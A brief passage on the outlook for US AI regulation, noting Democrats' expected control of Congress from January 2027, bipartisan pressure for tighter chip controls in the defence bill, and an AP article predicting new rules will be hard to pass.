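Congress may favour stricter rules once the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Members of both parties are already pressing for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that new rules will be hard to pass, because legislation moves slowly and Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back.
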